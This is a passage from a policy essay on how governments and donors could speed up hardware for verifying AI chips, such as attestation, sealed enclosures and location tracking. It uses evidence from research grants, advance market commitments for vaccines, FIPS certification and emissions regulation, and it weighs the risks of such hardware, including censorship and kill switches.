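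Buyers may also come to want proof about the models themselves. The Institute for Progress essay compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had been driven, so honest sellers gained from a device that showed the mileage. Similarly, an AI company might pay for hardware that proves its model passed a safety test.

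A market can pay for a measuring device and still need the law to protect the device from its owner. Dishonest car sellers wound back their odometers so often that the United States made it a federal offence. AI labs have a similar conflict of interest. A lab wants an enclosure that keeps thieves away from its model weights, but it will probably want to be able to open the enclosure itself for repairs. An inspector needs one that the lab can't open unnoticed. Most of the engineering for the lab's version would also work for the inspector's, but somebody other than the lab would have to control the keys and seals.

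In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and co-authors therefore expected commercial demand to combine with export rules. A US framework from January 2025 would have required strict protection for advanced models in data centres in many countries, and they hoped chipmakers would respond with hardware that could later support a treaty. In May 2025, one month after the report appeared, the US government announced that it was withdrawing the framework. The labs still want to protect their models from theft, but they have lost a legal reason to prove to outsiders that they have done so.

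### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimated how much the United States should spend to prevent AI from causing human extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual income of about $85,000 per person.

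The right amount also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, half of it avoidable, and that spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% across simulations with varied assumptions. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

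One percent of US national income is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). DT Next cites an estimate by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, that the world spent a little over $100 million, or about 0.03% of that amount, in a year on reducing AI's existential risk. If Jones is even roughly right, society is spending far too little on AI risk as a whole.

But his model is almost no help in judging chip security, because it treats all spending as a single pool and assumes how effective that pool is. At the same value per life, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $30 million hardware programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 110 million. Its supporters could easily believe that it would, but supporters of nearly any other safety project could believe the same of theirs, including a $30 million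 school for human inspectors.

Choosing between the hardware and the school requires judging how likely governments are to sign an agreement that needs the hardware, whether the hardware would be ready by then, and how much cheating it would catch that inspectors would miss. Jones didn't try to estimate these.

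## What can speed up a technology that someone else controls?

Nvidia designs its own chips, so people who want a safety feature on them can't add it themselves. They can pay for research, promise to buy chips with the feature, refuse to buy chips without it, or persuade a government to require it. Governments have tried all of these methods with other technologies, and economists have measured some of the results.

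### Public research money

When a government pays for research, total research may grow by less than the amount it funds if companies respond by doing less of their own, which economists call crowding out. This can happen when skilled people are scarce. For example, a public programme on tamper-resistant chips might just hire engineers away from chipmakers. Companies can also respond by doing more research, which is called crowding in. This can happen when public money pays for a laboratory that companies also use, when the results of publicly funded research help other firms in the industry, or when a firm had a good project but couldn't borrow enough for it.

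*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) measured which effect is larger. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The paper therefore used changes in defence budgets, which mostly follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When a military research budget rises, aerospace gets far more of the increase than textiles, whatever the prospects of either industry.

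A study of 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded research. Data on French firms also showed that public funding increased private research spending. For American aerospace in 2002, the study estimates that $3.0 billion of public defence research brought in another $1.9 billion from companies, or 64 cents per public dollar. Some of the benefit crossed borders, so a British programme on chip security might also lead American companies to do more.

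This is good evidence that crowding in is common, but it may not apply to Nvidia, which has no trouble raising money. It probably applies better to start-ups that make sealed enclosures. Moretti and colleagues also warn that they didn't compare defence research with other kinds, so defence research may not be the most efficient choice. Innovation Growth Lab's review *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* cites a return to society of 140–210% on non-defence public research. It also describes a study of US Department of Energy grants in which each patent by a grant recipient led to about three more by other inventors, often in fields the grants hadn't targeted. These extra patents benefit society, but a funder who needs a particular device can't rely on them to produce it.

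In the earlier worked example, outside money adds more when it funds features the chipmaker wouldn't pay for itself. The chipmaker spent $99 million on features that everyone wants and stopped because another dollar would not have paid for itself. If a donor gave it $5 million for those features, it would cut its own spending to $94 million and the total wouldn't change. A subsidy on every dollar would work, but the government would have to cover a sixth of the bill to raise spending to the ideal $119 million. That would cost $19.8 million, of which $16.5 million would go to work the company would have done anyway. If the chipmaker instead received $9 million for features that only safety users want, all of it would be additional, since the company was spending nothing on them.

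### How much should a funder specify?

The US Air Force gives research grants to small businesses. In its traditional competitions, it asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly lost. The two groups had similar scores, so later differences between them should come mostly from the grant. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that had never won one of these grants.

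| | Open competition | Specified competition |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first award | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Effect on chance of a later military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Effect on chance of venture capital investment | +12 points | No gain |
| Effect on chance of a patent | +8.9 points | No gain |
| Effect on chance of winning further small-business grants | None | Higher |

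The open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Open grants also helped firms that had applied to traditional competitions before, and vaguer traditional topics led to more patents than precise ones. Howell and colleagues think open competitions work partly because firms can suggest uses for their technology that the Air Force didn't know about.

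Funders of AI safety could use open competitions where companies already sell something close to what is needed, such as tools for checking attestation reports. The case is weaker for treaty hardware, because venture capital and patents are signs of commercial promise, and open grants had a larger advantage among firms outside the defence sector. An open competition on chip security might therefore attract mostly products that banks also want. A reasonable compromise is to specify the problem and leave the solution open. For example, a funder could ask for a way to show that nobody has opened a server, without requiring a wire mesh.

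### Promising to buy

A research grant pays for effort even if the project fails, whereas a guaranteed purchase pays only if somebody delivers the product. A guaranteed purchase also addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has built a factory, its customers can push the price down, because the company would rather sell cheaply than leave the factory idle. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. Similarly, a chipmaker might worry that after it has designed the hardware, governments will lose interest in a treaty.

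Donors piloted the idea with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the terms, explain them in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). A company had to sell its vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, it got a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year got 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as a bonus on its early sales. The bonus was $3.50 a dose, so it covered about the first 64 million of the 300 million doses the company would supply over the decade.

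Tying the money to capacity was important because, with a simple bonus per dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2016, the programme was supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Pneumococcal vaccination rates in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rates for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine at the rotavirus vaccine's pace. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

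Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which had begun developing their vaccines before the pledge. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Kremer and colleagues reply that rotavirus vaccine had worse shortages, though they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price.

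An evaluation for Gavi, the organisation that ran the programme, supports part of each side's case. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) found that the commitment had "very little influence" on research and development, but that it led both companies to expand their factories more than they had already planned. Gavi had spent another $1.2 billion of its own on the vaccine by then, so the results can't all be due to the commitment.

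There is therefore fairly good evidence that a guaranteed purchase can get companies to make more of something they already know how to make, but little evidence that it gets them to invent something new. For AI safety, a good candidate would be memory encryption that withstands physical tampering, because Intel once sold it on PCs, though for much less memory. Governments could promise an extra $2,000 for each of the first 100,000 AI servers that had it. This would cost them $200 million if a chipmaker delivered and nothing otherwise.

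Trials can show buyers whether a vaccine works, but not whether a chip will resist an attack nobody has thought of yet. A contract could therefore require part of the payment to be held back for several years and offered to anyone who breaks the chip.

### Buying only what passes a test

US federal agencies may protect their data only with cryptographic products that have passed an official test. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that the government treats data encrypted by an untested product as unencrypted. The test uses FIPS 140, the standard behind the sealed devices from IBM and Private Machines.

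The testing found security flaws in about half of the products submitted, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). By 2011 the figure was 61%, according to NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, and the makers corrected those flaws during testing. More than 350 suppliers had products on the approved list by then. A bank that buys one of these products gets the corrections too, even though it never asked for the test. The share of flawed products didn't fall between the two surveys, perhaps because the tests got harder or because makers relied on the laboratories to find their mistakes. Passing doesn't prove that a product would withstand a skilled attacker, because the laboratories check it against a fixed list of requirements.

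Certification is slow. An Amazon security module spent at least 377 days in the queue, 329 of them waiting for a review to begin, according to sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*. NIST now issues two-year interim certificates to reduce the backlog. Nvidia's customers move to a new generation of chips about every two years, so a chip that spent a year in the queue would lose half its time as the leading product.

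Government purchasing rules can also influence private buyers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities adopted the standard faster than developers in similar cities without such a policy, although the rule didn't apply to them. More architects and contractors also trained in the standard, and the effect reached neighbouring cities. Simcoe and Toffel think developers had been waiting for trained suppliers while suppliers waited for demand, and that the cities' orders provided that demand.

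Chipmakers and auditors could be stuck in the same way. If governments bought only AI servers whose makers published the measurements that attestation requires, chipmakers would have a reason to publish them, and auditors could check reports against them. But Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their result where the government is a small customer or where private buyers gain little. Governments account for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, but they probably buy a much smaller share of AI chips. Private owners also gain from green buildings, which command higher rents. Purchasing rules should therefore work better for published measurements, which banks also want, than for a record of everything a data centre has run.

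### Requiring it by law

A legal requirement can work even when a company would lose money by adding a feature. In the earlier example of two chipmakers, leaving out a protection that slowed its chips earned a company 2 more if its rival included the protection and 4 more if its rival also left it out. If inspectors caught every violation, a fine of more than 4 would lead both companies to include the protection, and each would earn 12 instead of 10. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, the fine would have to be more than 16.

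Companies will look for the cheapest way to comply with a rule, which may not be the one lawmakers had in mind. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2021) studied a European Union rule meant to cut new cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 18%. He found that carmakers cut their official emissions by 14%, partly with better technology and partly by gaming the tests, rather than by selling smaller cars or shifting their sales towards cleaner models. The rule missed its target and, on his estimates, did not leave society better off. He concludes that more accurate tests and stronger enforcement would have made the rule worthwhile, even though cars would have cost more.

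A law on chip tracking, such as the Chip Security Act, could have the same problem. A chipmaker might comply by installing software that reports the right location in a demonstration but that a smuggler can easily switch off. Regulators could guard against this by secretly buying 50 chips through ordinary distributors, moving them to another country and counting how many the system detects.

### Small sums for the last step

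Philanthropists have offered only a few million dollars a year for verification hardware, far too little to influence Nvidia's plans. But small sums can do a lot to adapt a commercial product for safety use. In the worked example, the first $1 million spent on features that only safety users want produces $6.9 million in benefits. Another $1 million for features that commercial users also want would produce only $1.2 million, provided it added to existing spending rather than replacing it. The advantage shrinks as spending grows, and the ninth million spent on safety-only features produces about $1.1 million.

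OpenMined's donor-funded audit software fits this pattern, but it is a single success, and nobody has measured what a typical grant of this kind achieves. Other good candidates for funding are teams that try to break new security features and training for the auditors who will use those features.

A donor can also make a law easier to pass by paying for a prototype, which supporters can use to answer claims that the idea is infeasible. The Institute for Progress essay recommends funding one focused team instead of separate academic grants, which it predicts would produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the leading chips. The team would aim for a working demonstration and open specifications, which industry would then turn into a product.

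### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Gap | Example | Remedy that fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many customers want the feature, but it is late or weak | Published measurements for attestation | A common standard and government purchasing rules | Slow certification |
| Only safety users want it, and the maker doesn't mind | Audit software; sealed enclosures | Grants for a prototype, then a guaranteed purchase | Nobody buys the finished product |
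| The maker would lose sales by adding it | Location checks; records for inspectors | A legal requirement or a rival supplier | Token compliance |

The right remedy can change over time. Location checks were in the last row of the table until new export rules gave Nvidia's customers a reason to accept tracking. If the US government took over advanced AI development, it would become the main customer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that such a project should develop its own verification technology, including controls built into chips.

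Attracting a rival supplier can sometimes help where money alone can't. Gavi held back part of the vaccine fund to attract a third manufacturer, and in 2019 the Serum Institute of India qualified with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2 a dose, compared with the $2.90 existing suppliers charged. But this took 12 years from the original pledge. Boston Consulting Group also found that Pfizer and GSK expanded less than they might have because Gavi was reserving money for a competitor.

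AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Any of them could offer features for inspectors that Nvidia refuses to add, but they would need customers who wanted those features. A company trying to hide its work from inspectors would keep buying from Nvidia, so only a law or treaty could get the features onto every chip.

### Fixing the wrong design

Officials who write a standard or a law may choose a technology that turns out badly. If a 2024 law had required chipmakers to sign location reports with P-256, it would have locked in an algorithm that the NSA now wants operators to track down. The Air Force's experience also suggests that officials often don't know what to ask for.

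The usual answer is to specify results and let companies choose the method, but somebody then has to measure the results. The European rule on car emissions left the method open, and carmakers exploited the tests. A more promising approach combines a broad requirement with tests that change every year and a deadline for replacing any method that researchers break. This would cost companies more than a fixed rule, and chipmakers could reasonably ask for several years' notice of anything that affects a chip's circuits.

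### The same tools in other hands

Hardware that lets an inspector check a chip also gives power to whoever sets the rules. The Institute for Progress essay suggests that chips could one day prove that nobody had trained a model on data useful for making biological weapons. A government could use the same check to keep banned political writing out of every model in the country. Another possible use is copy protection, which was the main purpose of Intel's first enclaves. A chip that accepts only approved models might block dangerous ones, but it could also stop customers from running a competitor's free model.

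The essay presents it as an advantage that exporters could keep "fine-grained guarantees" about how chips are used abroad. Its proposed enclosure would also wipe the chip's secrets and disable the chip if it detected tampering. This gives foreign customers a particular reason to worry, because a country that filled its data centres with such chips would have to trust that no foreign government could trigger the mechanism on purpose. Nvidia's objection to kill switches is much stronger against this enclosure than against location checks.

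Enclaves can also protect wrongdoers. If a cloud company can't read its customers' data, it can't notice when a customer is using an AI model to plan a cyberattack, unless the protected software includes its own monitoring.

Designers can reduce these dangers. Hardware that only reports what a chip is doing can't stop anyone's work, though a government could still punish people based on the reports. Open designs would let buyers search for hidden functions. For export controls, a mechanism that can only sign timed replies would be enough, and it would be hard to turn into a tool for censorship.

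Updates are the most difficult part. The Institute for Progress wants chips to accept updates after sale, because researchers will find flaws and policies will change. But whoever can sign an update can also change the rules. If designers fix the rules permanently, nobody can abuse or repair them later. Requiring several governments to approve each update would help if those governments distrust one another, since each could veto the others' abuses. It would do much less for people whose own government abuses the chips, because the other signatories may not care what it does at home.
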